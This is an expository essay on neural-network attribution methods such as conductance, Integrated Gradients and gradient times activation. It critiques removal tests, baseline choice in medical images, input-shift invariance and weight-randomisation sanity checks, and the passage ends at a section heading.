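In the version published at ICLR 2019, Dhamdhere and colleagues left the image results unchanged and added a similar test on text. The network in this test sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number or a date. With five filters, conductance reached 86.58%, internal influence 80.58% and gradient times activation 73.16%. The test set had 566 questions, which makes this result more reliable than the image results. With ten filters, however, conductance led gradient times activation by only about one percentage point.

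The 2019 version omits the removal experiments on both networks without giving a reason. It still says that relatively few filters determine each prediction, though it no longer includes the experiment that supported this. The correlations and the figure of 3.7 filters therefore come only from the preprint.

### The sentiment classifier

The second network in the preprint classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It represents each word as an embedding, a list of 50 numbers. Its 256 filters slide over the text in windows of three to six words, and the network keeps only each filter's highest value. These 256 values pass through a layer of ten units to the output.

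Dhamdhere and colleagues repeated the removal test on 100 sentences. The correlation with the effect of removal was 0.88 for conductance, 0.19 for activation and 0.99 for gradient times activation. For internal influence it was −0.43, so filters with higher influence tended to have lower removal scores.

Internal influence gives the wrong sign here because it leaves out whether a filter's value rose or fell, as in the earlier example of y = −x. According to the preprint, this was widespread because the numbers in the word embeddings were mostly negative. Unlike internal influence, conductance multiplies by these numbers.

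This explanation seems to work only if the filters' values can fall below zero. If a ReLU kept them at zero or above, removing a filter would usually change the output in the direction its gradient indicates, and internal influence would tend to get the sign right. The preprint doesn't say whether the filters were measured before or after a ReLU.

Leino and colleagues replied to the wider criticism that internal influence can give unintuitive results. They said that internal influence measures sensitivity, not attribution, and that they see no reason why sensitivities should add up to the change in the output. They also point to two measures of voting power from game theory, only one of which satisfies completeness. The appropriate measure depends on how independent the voters are.

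The reply is fair about completeness, but someone who used internal influence to find the filters that led the classifier to label a review positive could still get the signs reversed.

### Positive filters, negative filters and negation

Dhamdhere and colleagues then computed the conductance of all 256 filters on about 4,000 sentences and plotted only the signs. Very few filters had positive conductance on some sentences and negative conductance on others. They call this a division of labour, in which nearly every filter captures either positive or negative sentiment.

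The split may be weaker evidence of what the filters detect than it seems. The correlation of 0.99 for gradient times activation suggests that the part of the network above the filters is close to linear, at least near each input. If it is, a filter's contribution is roughly a fixed weight times the change in its value from the baseline. Any filter whose value usually changes in the same direction would then have a contribution of the same sign on nearly every sentence, whatever it detects. Showing that a filter captures positive sentiment would also require looking at the phrases that raise its value.

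They did look at phrases for negation. They fed the network "this is not good" and found three filters with high conductance whose credit came largely from the words "not good". To see whether these filters did the same elsewhere, they searched the 4,000 sentences for others on which any of the three had high conductance, and printed eight. They did the same for "not bad" and printed ten. They concluded from this that the network "does understand negations" and has dedicated filters for them.

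The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Of the eight sentences for "not good", only three contain the word "not". Others have weakening words such as "barely" and "mildly", and two have neither. The caption mentions "some stray errors". The list for "not bad" is much more consistent, and nine of its ten sentences contain a negative word such as "never" or "can't". But the preprint doesn't report how many sentences qualified, how the printed ones were chosen, or how many sentences with a negation did not activate these filters.

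Even a perfect list wouldn't show that the filters handle negation, because a filter that only detects the word "never" would produce much the same sentences. Handling negation means reversing the effect of the word that follows, so that "not" makes "good" count against the film and "bad" count for it. The 2019 version adds that "not bad" relies on different filters from "not good". This fits a network that has learned two common phrases at least as well as one that has learned a rule. Neither version reports a better test, which would be to remove the three filters and check whether the network then scores "not good" like "good" while its scores for sentences without a negation stay the same.

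### Does removal favour gradient times activation?

Gradient times activation outperformed conductance in both removal tests. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the test method, which they say artificially favours a measure based on one gradient because removing filters one by one is much like computing a gradient with a large step.

The mathematics supports them up to a point. For a unit with value y, the standard straight-line estimate of the effect of removal is

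F(y) − F(0) ≈ y × ∂F/∂y

The right-hand side is gradient times activation. Researchers who prune networks, deleting parts to make them smaller and faster, use it to estimate the effect of removing a unit. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) derives it as an estimate of how much the network's training error would change without a given filter. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows the same step for a single activation set to zero. So the test compared four measures on how well they predict a quantity that one of them was built to predict.

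However, the estimate may be poor, because it is exact only if the output changes linearly as y goes to zero. Language model researchers use a similar method called attribution patching, which estimates from one gradient what would happen if a component took the value it has on a different input. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as those effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested the method on whole layers of two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The estimate closely tracked the real effect in one model but not in the other.

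Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the curvature of the network downstream of the unit. In the language models they studied, this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so it's hard to tell from the unit alone whether the estimate will be accurate. The scores of 0.92 and 0.99 show that in GoogLeNet and the sentiment network, removing one filter changes the output roughly as the slope of the output with respect to that filter suggests.

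Dhamdhere and colleagues discount the removal test where conductance loses and accept it where conductance wins, which is partly fair. They stated the test's bias openly and said that it would separate conductance and gradient times activation from the other two measures, which it did. But they also present conductance's "high degree of agreement" with removal as evidence in its favour. If the test favours any measure that resembles a one-gradient estimate, conductance may have scored well for the same reason. Conductance and gradient times activation are identical when the network is linear above the filters and the filters are at zero on the baseline.

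Any doubt about single removals as a standard applies equally to conductance and gradient times activation. If single removals are a good standard, gradient times activation is better than conductance and takes far less computation. If they aren't, the figures of 0.79 and 0.88 are weak support for conductance. Either way, the removal tests count against activation, and against internal influence as a guide to what removal will do. The case for conductance over gradient times activation then depends on the class-recognition tests and the argument from saturation.

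### The retest on handwritten digits

Later in 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues removed many units at once, which is less like taking a gradient. They used a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a black image as the baseline. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of units whose values differed most from their values on the black image and reset them all together to those baseline values. They measured error as the absolute difference between the resulting change in the output and the sum of the removed units' scores, averaged over inputs.

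The design fixes several problems with the earlier test. It tests every method on the same units, because the choice of units doesn't depend on any method's scores. The error measures whether the scores match the size of the effects, not only whether the two rise and fall together. Conductance measures change from the baseline, so removal sets each unit to its baseline value. Dhamdhere and colleagues had set filters to zero, though a filter may be nonzero on the black baseline image.

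| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

Conductance did no better than a single gradient multiplied by the unit's difference from its baseline value, and it took about 40 times as long even with ten steps. Using 100 steps didn't help, so the error doesn't come from a coarse approximation of the integral. Completeness makes conductance exact when every unit in the layer is reset to its baseline value, but that evidently didn't help when only a tenth of them were reset.

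DeepLIFT with default settings had a 43% lower error than conductance in the second layer and an 8% lower error in the first. The improvement comes from the RevealCancel rule, because the Rescale rule alone did no better than the other methods. The default settings apply RevealCancel to the fully connected layers near the output. Shrikumar and Kundaje helped create DeepLIFT and tested it on a small network from their own earlier paper, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. They also don't report how large the changes in the output were, so an error of 255 is hard to judge except against the other rows.

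"How Important Is a Neuron?" cautions against generalising from the similar results of conductance and the single gradient, because a single gradient fails when units saturate. The warning is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. In the 2018 removal tests, a single gradient did at least as well as conductance in every comparison between the two.

### Two units that can replace each other

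A network with two hidden units shows what a single gradient misses and why removing one unit at a time won't reveal it. Suppose that y1 and y2 each copy one input, and

F = min(y1 + y2, 1)

Both units are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so F goes from 0 to 1. Either unit alone can bring F to its maximum.

Along the straight line from baseline to input, both units equal α and their sum is 2α, which reaches the ceiling at α = 1/2. The gradient of F with respect to each unit is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Each unit rises by 0.5 over the first half, so its conductance is 0.5. At the input, both gradients are 0, so gradient times activation is 0 for each unit.

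| Units set to 0 | Actual fall in F | Sum of conductances | Sum of gradient times activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y1 and y2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either unit changes nothing, because the other keeps F at 1. In a test that removes one unit at a time, gradient times activation would therefore be right for both units and conductance wrong for both. When both units are removed together, conductance predicts the effect exactly, while gradient times activation misses all of it. *AtP* (2024), a study of attribution patching in language models, lists saturation and cancellation between positive and negative effects among the method's known failure modes.

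The effect of removing y1 is 0, which is the right number for an engineer who wants to know whether the network can do without y1. The conductance of y1 is 0.5, its share of the rise in F when both units rise together, which is the right number for someone who wants to account for the whole output. It would be a mistake to conclude from the 0 that the network doesn't use y1, or from the 0.5 that F would fall by half without it.

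Conductance can give the same score to a unit that the network can easily spare and to one that it needs. If the output were y1 × y2 instead, each unit would again have a conductance of 0.5, but removing either one would reduce the output to 0. Redundancy also lowers each unit's score. With ten interchangeable units under the same ceiling, each has a conductance of only 0.1, and a list of the most important units might leave out all ten.

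When two filters can fully replace each other, gradient times activation and the effect of removing one filter are both zero. The close agreement between these two measures in GoogLeNet is therefore not evidence that such filters are rare. Some of the gap between the correlations of 0.79 and 0.92 may come from conductance giving credit to filters that have a backup, but the published correlations aren't enough to tell how much.

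Dhamdhere and colleagues call the sentiment network's behaviour redundant, by which they mean that many filters influence each prediction. Filters can do this without serving as backups for one another. The near-perfect score of gradient times activation suggests that most of the filters with a sizeable slope add their own share to the output, and that the others don't compensate when one is removed.

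Finding backups requires removing units in groups, and there are too many groups to try them all. GoogLeNet's 5,484 filters form about 15 million pairs. *Neuron Shapley* applies Shapley values to hidden units, so each unit's score accounts for its interactions with other units. Removing just the 30 highest-scoring filters effectively destroyed the ImageNet accuracy of Inception-v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet. But in the example with two interchangeable units, the Shapley values are also 0.5 each. Averaging over groups gives a fairer score than removing one unit at a time, but one can't tell from the average alone that the units are interchangeable.

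Removing units in groups also makes the validity problem worse, because each additional filter removed takes the network's internal state further from anything that occurred in training. Units that preserve the output when the rest are removed are not necessarily relevant to it. *Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) describes a pruning algorithm that looks for irrelevant units to keep and still meets the usual objective for pruning.

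## Changing the baseline in medical images

Conductance measures change from a baseline, so the scores in the removal tests depended on the baseline Dhamdhere and colleagues chose. Integrated Gradients (IG) scores also depend on the baseline. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero, however the model uses it.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk partly from blood sugar and has correctly learned that very low levels are dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, IG attributes none of the prediction to blood sugar, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

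Hidden units have a similar problem, as the small network from earlier shows. Its input is (2, 1), and the baseline so far was (0, 0). At a baseline of (1, 1), unit a is 2, unit b is 0 and the output is 1. The output at the input is 0.5, so the amount to divide is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

| Baseline | IG of x1 | IG of x2 | Conductance of a | Conductance of b | Sum for each pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
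| (0, 0) | −1/3 | 5/6 | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The score of x2 drops to zero because x2 is 1 in both the baseline and the input. Unit a rises from 2 to 3, but its effect on the output is capped once a reaches 1, so its conductance is also zero. Setting a to 0 at the input still lowers the output by 1. Its conductance now matches the effect of resetting a to 2, its value at the new baseline, which leaves the output unchanged.

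### When black means disease

A black image is supposed to represent the absence of information, but in some medical images darkness is the symptom. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied this problem on three kinds of image, with a separate classifier for each:

- Manometry uses a catheter with sensors to map the pressure in the oesophagus during a swallow. Several of the six classes involve weak or absent contractions, which appear as low values.
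- In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall. It can appear as a dark region on a chest X-ray.
- Brain tumours on MRI scans mostly look bright, because of the contrast agent.

An all-black manometry image resembles an oesophagus that doesn't contract, so IG with a black baseline gives the least credit to the pixels that show the disease.

Geiger and colleagues propose a counterfactual baseline, a generated image of how the patient's scan would look if the patient were healthy. They require a baseline to look like a real scan, stay close to the input, and give a neutral output for the disease. They make these images in two ways. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the scan into a list of numbers, which their program adjusts until the classifier is 99% confident that the decoded image is healthy. A diffusion model adds noise to the scan and then removes it while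 steering towards the "healthy" label, without using the classifier.

An expert's mask marks the diseased region in each test image. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell outside the mask, so lower is better. The figures come from 80 manometry images, 263 X-rays and 277 MRI scans.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
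| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy of the input | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Average over 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Counterfactual (VAE) | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The rows for the black and white baselines mostly fit the mechanism. Black works much better than white for bright tumours, and white works slightly better for dark patches of air. Manometry doesn't fit, since white should help with weak contractions but does slightly worse than black. The scores pool all the disease classes, so images with too much pressure, if there are any, might mask the effect.

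A counterfactual baseline scored best on each data set, though a simple blur did about as well on the X-rays. Even with the best baseline, most of the attribution fell outside the mask. How bad that is depends on the size of the diseased region, because a map that spread its scores evenly over a scan with a small tumour would put nearly all of the attribution outside the mask.

A healthy baseline isn't enough by itself. When Geiger and colleagues used a random healthy patient's scan as the baseline, 83%, 94% and 75% of the attribution fell outside the mask on the three data sets, which is worse than with a black baseline on two of them. Another patient's anatomy differs everywhere, and IG spreads attribution over all those differences.

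### Overlap with the mask and faithfulness

The masks mark where the disease is, which may not be what the classifier used. Geiger and colleagues call overlap with the mask a measure of plausibility, yet they conclude that counterfactual baselines give "more faithful" attributions, which the overlap scores don't support. They also ran ablation tests but decided not to rely on them, so they have no direct test of faithfulness on the real scans.

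A counterfactual baseline could improve overlap with the mask for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. On average, the generators changed pixels inside the mask about 1.7 to 5.4 times as much as pixels outside it. IG multiplies the gradient by this change, so attribution would shift towards the mask even if the classifier's gradients were spread evenly over the scan.

A counterfactual baseline can also hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises a pneumothorax partly by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. If the generated healthy image still contains the tube, IG attributes nothing to the tube, and the map looks excellent to a radiologist. Running the classifier on the healthy image might reveal the problem, because a classifier that relied on the tube alone would still predict disease. This check would miss a classifier that uses the tube only when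 there is also a dark patch, because its output on the healthy image would be neutral.

Some evidence suggests that much of the localisation comes from the classifier's gradients. Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between the scan and its counterfactual as the map, without gradients. Between 87% and 97% of this map fell outside the mask, clearly more than for IG with the same counterfactuals.

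In their most informative test, they pasted a tumour-shaped object into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to tell the two halves apart. The original scan is then an exact counterfactual, and the object is what separates the classes, so a map's overlap with the object is much closer to a test of faithfulness. The maps got steadily worse as the baseline moved from the original scan through the generated counterfactuals to black. But the maps were guaranteed to do well with the original scan as the baseline, because every pixel outside the object is then unchanged and must score zero.

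They also prove a bound for classifiers with smooth, bounded gradients:

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF\*)‖ ≤ C × ‖b − CF\*‖

Here CF\* is the perfect counterfactual, b is the baseline used, and C depends on the classifier and on how far the scan is from CF\*. A baseline closer to CF\* therefore has a smaller worst-case error, though it won't necessarily give a better map in any particular case. The error is also measured against the map from CF\*, which assumes that this map is the ideal, and the example of the tube gives reason to doubt that.

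### A shift that the network cancels

The choice of baseline can change a map even when the network's behaviour stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and made a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The first layer of the original computes w·x + b for each unit, so adding a constant m to every image would change this by w·m. They subtracted w·m from b to cancel the change, which kept every hidden unit and output the same.

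Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input gave different maps because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values. IG maps also differed with an all-zero baseline, but not with a black baseline, which is an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. That value was 0 for the first network and −1 for the second, so the black baseline shifted with the images. The all-zero baseline did not shift, so it was black for the first network and white for the second.

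The same thing happens in the small network. Subtracting 1 from both inputs turns (2, 1) into (1, 0), and changing the constants in a and b cancels the shift. A baseline of (0, 0) now corresponds to the old (1, 1), so the scores change from the first row of the earlier table to the second. The conductance of unit a drops from 1 to 0, although a has the same value as before for every input.

Kindermans and colleagues then found a shift that changed the IG maps even with the black baseline. They added a chequered pattern to every image and again cancelled it in the first layer. The pattern appeared in the IG maps for every baseline they tried. In a similar experiment, they used a drawing of a cat to design a shift to make gradient times input produce a map of their choice.

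They conclude that methods which fail this test can't be relied on. For IG, this seems too harsh. Lundstrom and colleagues discuss affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when someone rescales the input and the baseline together and adjusts the model to match, as in a change from Fahrenheit to Celsius. IG has this property, so the map would not have changed if the baseline in the chequered experiment had been black plus the chequered pattern. The failure came from the rule for choosing the baseline, such as "all zeros" or "the lowest pixel value everywhere".

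This is still a practical problem because people often use rules for choosing a baseline without thinking about them. Captum's default baseline is zeros, and if an earlier step has subtracted the average colour from each photograph, zero represents that average colour, not black. Someone might notice the mistake if the attribution map of a photograph looks odd. Kindermans and colleagues point out that this is harder with audio and text, where inspecting a map is difficult or doesn't help.

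### The path and the uniqueness claims

Even with a fixed baseline, the scores depend on the path from the baseline to the input. In the small network, moving x1 first and then x2 from (0, 0) gives them scores of 0 and 1/2, while IG's straight line gives −1/3 and 5/6. Sundararajan and colleagues made two uniqueness claims for the straight line, and neither holds as stated.

Lundstrom and colleagues read the first claim, that only path methods satisfy the basic axioms, as covering only paths that never double back and averages of them. Their counterexample is the function x1 × x2 with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0). On the second leg, x1 rises while x2 is 1, which contributes +1 to its score. On the third, x2 falls while x1 is 1, which contributes −1 to its score. The scores (1, −1) satisfy the axioms, but a path that never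 doubles back could not produce them, since the function never falls when an input rises.

The axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added rules out such negative scores. The repair covers smooth functions, but it extends to networks with ReLU or max operations only if the paths almost never run along the boundaries where the gradient jumps. A whole family of methods, including Shapley values, still satisfies the axioms. It is an open question whether the original axioms allow anything besides path methods when paths may double back.

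The second claim was that IG is the only path method that treats symmetric inputs alike. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas with pointing out that other paths do this too. For example, if a path moves the inputs with the largest changes first, two interchangeable inputs with the same values still move together and get the same score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* later gave sets of axioms that do single out IG. One set consists of completeness, linearity, the rule that an unused input gets no credit, and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity roughly means that an input with a higher gradient throughout should not get a lower score for the same change.

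These results support the straight-line path if one accepts the axioms, but they assume the baseline has already been chosen. In the medical study, the baseline mattered more than the path. Guided IG, which adapts its path to the model's output, scored the same to two decimal places as ordinary IG with a black baseline on all three data sets. That is a little odd for an adaptive path, so the result needs repeating.

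Doubling back also matters for hidden units. If a unit rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, and the output depends on it only during the rise, its conductance is 1, even though it ends at its baseline value. IG would have to give zero to an input that ended at its baseline value.

Lundstrom and colleagues also used a black baseline to test whether conductance finds useful units in ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier. They averaged each unit's conductance over the training photographs and removed units in order of that average. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring units first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring first did less damage than a random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, and they suggest that importance is spread evenly there.

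They also tested their method for one region of a map on a photograph of two traffic lights. They ranked the units in a convolutional layer by the credit that flowed through them from the right-hand light and removed the top 1%. The attribution moved to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead ranked units by conductance for the whole photograph, confidence fell to 0.939 and the map became scattered. This is good evidence that the ranking finds the units responsible for that part of the map. But IG produced both the ranking and the maps used to check it, so the test can't show whether black was a sensible baseline.

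### Compared with what?

One reply is that choosing a baseline means choosing which question to ask, so no single baseline is correct. Sarpong and Commey say that the reference answers "Compared to what?" and the path answers "Along what trajectory?", and that every attribution method makes such assumptions. On this view, the two maps in manometry disagree because they explain different comparisons. The map from a black baseline explains why the classifier's output differs from its output for an oesophagus with no pressure, while the map from a counterfactual explains why it differs from the output for a healthy version of the same patient.

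This seems right, and it explains why completeness can't be used to choose a baseline, since it holds for all of them. But some baselines are still better than others. A doctor wants a comparison with a healthy patient, and few people have any use for a comparison with random noise. A classifier's output on noise may also mean very little, because its training didn't determine what that output should be. And the reply only works if whoever publishes a heatmap also publishes the baseline, since the heatmap alone doesn't show which comparison it makes.

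Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, avoids depending on a single baseline by drawing many at random from the training data and averaging the IG scores. The averaged scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem, because someone now has to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single one.

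Averaging over 50 training images as baselines barely helped on manometry and X-rays, and on brain scans it did ten points worse than a black baseline. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals did about as well as using one. An average can also be hard to interpret. For the two baselines in the small network, the average conductance of unit a is 1/2, which is not the correct value for either one, and the average scores of the two inputs, −5/12 and 5/12, add up to zero.

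### Small changes in the input

Critics also object that attribution maps can change a lot when the input changes very little. How much the method contributes to this depends on the model. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that if the model's gradient changes smoothly, IG attributions can't change abruptly. The limit on how fast they change depends on how steep the model is and how quickly its gradient varies. Networks with ReLU or max operations have no such guarantee.

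Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual stability tests count changes in the model's behaviour as faults in the attribution method. These tests compare the maps of two inputs that look alike, but the model may process those inputs differently. In one of their examples, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies. A faithful map should change if the network processes the noisy image differently.

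They therefore compared maps only for inputs that were close to each other and got nearly the same logit. They generated these inputs with a separate small network for each image and tested eight attribution methods on good and poor classifiers. Under their measure, the methods ranked in the same order for both. Under an older measure, IG ranked last on a good classifier of small photographs and fourth on a poor one, so its rank depended partly on how well the model was trained.

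A matching logit is weak evidence that the model is using the same features, because different features can add up to the same score. In the small network, by contrast, IG's scores jump near (1, 1) while the output barely changes. Kiourti and colleagues' measure would rightly penalize IG for this jump, since the unit that causes it contributes almost nothing to the output.

Stability is also a poor measure of faithfulness. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input, was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity measures how well the scores of groups of pixels predict the effect of removing them. IG was among the less stable methods but had higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between stability and fidelity. There may be, since a method that returned the same map for every input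 would be perfectly stable but wouldn't explain any of the model's predictions.

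## Randomising the weights of an image classifier

A method that returned the same map for every network would explain as little as one that returned the same map for every input. If the map of a meerkat looks the same after someone has destroyed everything the network learned about meerkats, it can't have been showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this premise. (A saliency map is another name for an attribution map.)

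*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* begins with an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a model or training data. Its output looks strikingly similar to some attribution maps of Inception v3. An edge detector would outline a bird whatever the network did, so a crisp outline in an attribution map is not enough to show that the network recognised the bird by its shape, though a viewer may conclude that it did.

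### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map of an image for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised a single layer while leaving the others as trained. They used Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They randomised Inception v3 in 17 blocks.

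The label test compares two networks with the same architecture, one trained on correctly labelled images and the other on the same images with the labels shuffled. The second network can only memorise, so Adebayo and colleagues trained it until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images. On new images it did no better than guessing. In their example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, an explanation that stays the same after the shuffling can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

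They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one using the raw scores and the other their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. As a baseline for no similarity, they compared the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

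### Which methods failed

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which gives cleaner-looking maps. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. It averages each filter's gradients over the image to get a weight, takes the weighted sum of the filters' outputs, and keeps only the positive values. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps together.

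Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps hardly changed on any of the networks, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They also found that guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for a network trained to estimate children's ages from their bones and for the same network with completely random weights. This may be because guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, as Nie and colleagues found in a theoretical analysis.

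The paper reports that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Gradients clearly did, but the result for Grad-CAM depends on how similarity is measured. Its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals by SSIM as those of the two methods that failed. The paper sets no threshold for how much a map has to change to pass.

The label test gave a less clear result. Plain gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so they would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled. This result supports a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that some methods are independent of the data.

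Integrated Gradients (IG) and gradient times input had mixed results. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible in the attribution maps after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. But the rank correlation between the signed attributions before and after randomisation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### How the image gets into the map

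Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by the input's difference from the baseline. For a linear model F = Σ wᵢxᵢ, the gradient is the same everywhere and IG reduces to

IGᵢ(x) = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

With a black baseline, the attribution map is the image with each pixel multiplied by its weight, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image. If the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, a pixel ten times as bright as its neighbour gets the larger absolute score about 94% of the time.

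Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each of several ImageNet photographs by two different sets of random numbers, without using a network. Both products looked mostly like the original photograph. They concluded that methods that multiply the input by its gradients could mostly return the input when the gradients are noisy, as they tend to be in image networks.

IG is still right about the random linear model. Setting pixel i to black changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so bright pixels do tend to matter more, and a faithful map of that model would look like a noisy photograph. The experiment shows that a recognisable object in an IG map is poor evidence that the network has learned to recognise the object. Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks among the problems that often trace back to a method's own assumptions, and here the assumption is that black means "absent".

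### The reply about signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had made the stronger claim that random and trained networks produce visually and quantitatively similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent IG, defended it in a note about that paper.

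They traced the high correlations to the analysis, which took absolute values and included pixels that are black in both the image and the baseline. IG always scores such pixels zero, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Two maps that share this many zeros have a rank correlation of about 0.98 even if their other scores are unrelated positive numbers, because both maps rank the same pixels at the bottom.

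Sundararajan and Taly repeated the weight test on 50 MNIST images with different versions of the correlation:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation with the trained network's map |
| --- | --- |
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from multiplying by the input. When images were multiplied by random vectors instead of gradients, the average correlation between two such products was 0.424.

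They also pointed out that a heatmap hides the size of the scores. By completeness, the IG scores add up to the change in the output, and this sum approached zero as they randomised the network. If a program stretches every map to the full range of colours, a map with almost no attribution looks as strong as the original.

Sundararajan and Taly's reply refutes the claim that IG scores are quantitatively insensitive to the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* took the reply into account by also reporting signed correlations. The warning about pictures still holds, and Sundararajan and Taly largely accept it. They say that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, that displaying attributions needs more work, and that they haven't shown IG to be trustworthy.

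### The influence of the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defended guided backpropagation by questioning the choice of test images. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A trained network should rely on the digit, but a random network may also respond to it because the image contains nothing else. The correct maps for the two networks could then be similar, so a method that produced correct maps could fail the test.

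In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder. It determines which images the test uses and also what the trained network learns. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the effect of training over several tasks to which the same image could belong:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the attribution map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test is the special case with only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

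They designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. In one, half of the MNIST images had their bottom half deleted, and the network had to identify those images. In another, some images contained a rectangle or circle beside the digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and a second learned to identify the digit, and both networks reached 99% accuracy. A third task put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on this task reached about 77% accuracy.

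On these tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both pictures. Plain gradients showed the same difference between the two networks.

Their example maps refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. But their only evidence is these maps, which were judged by eye without similarity scores, and it doesn't overturn the original result. Most people who use these methods have ordinary photographs, and when such a photograph has one object in the middle, a user still can't tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything.

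Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map should depend on the model, but they worry that the test may be too weak to be useful. Once they control for the task, both methods pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either one.

### Noise and the layers that survive

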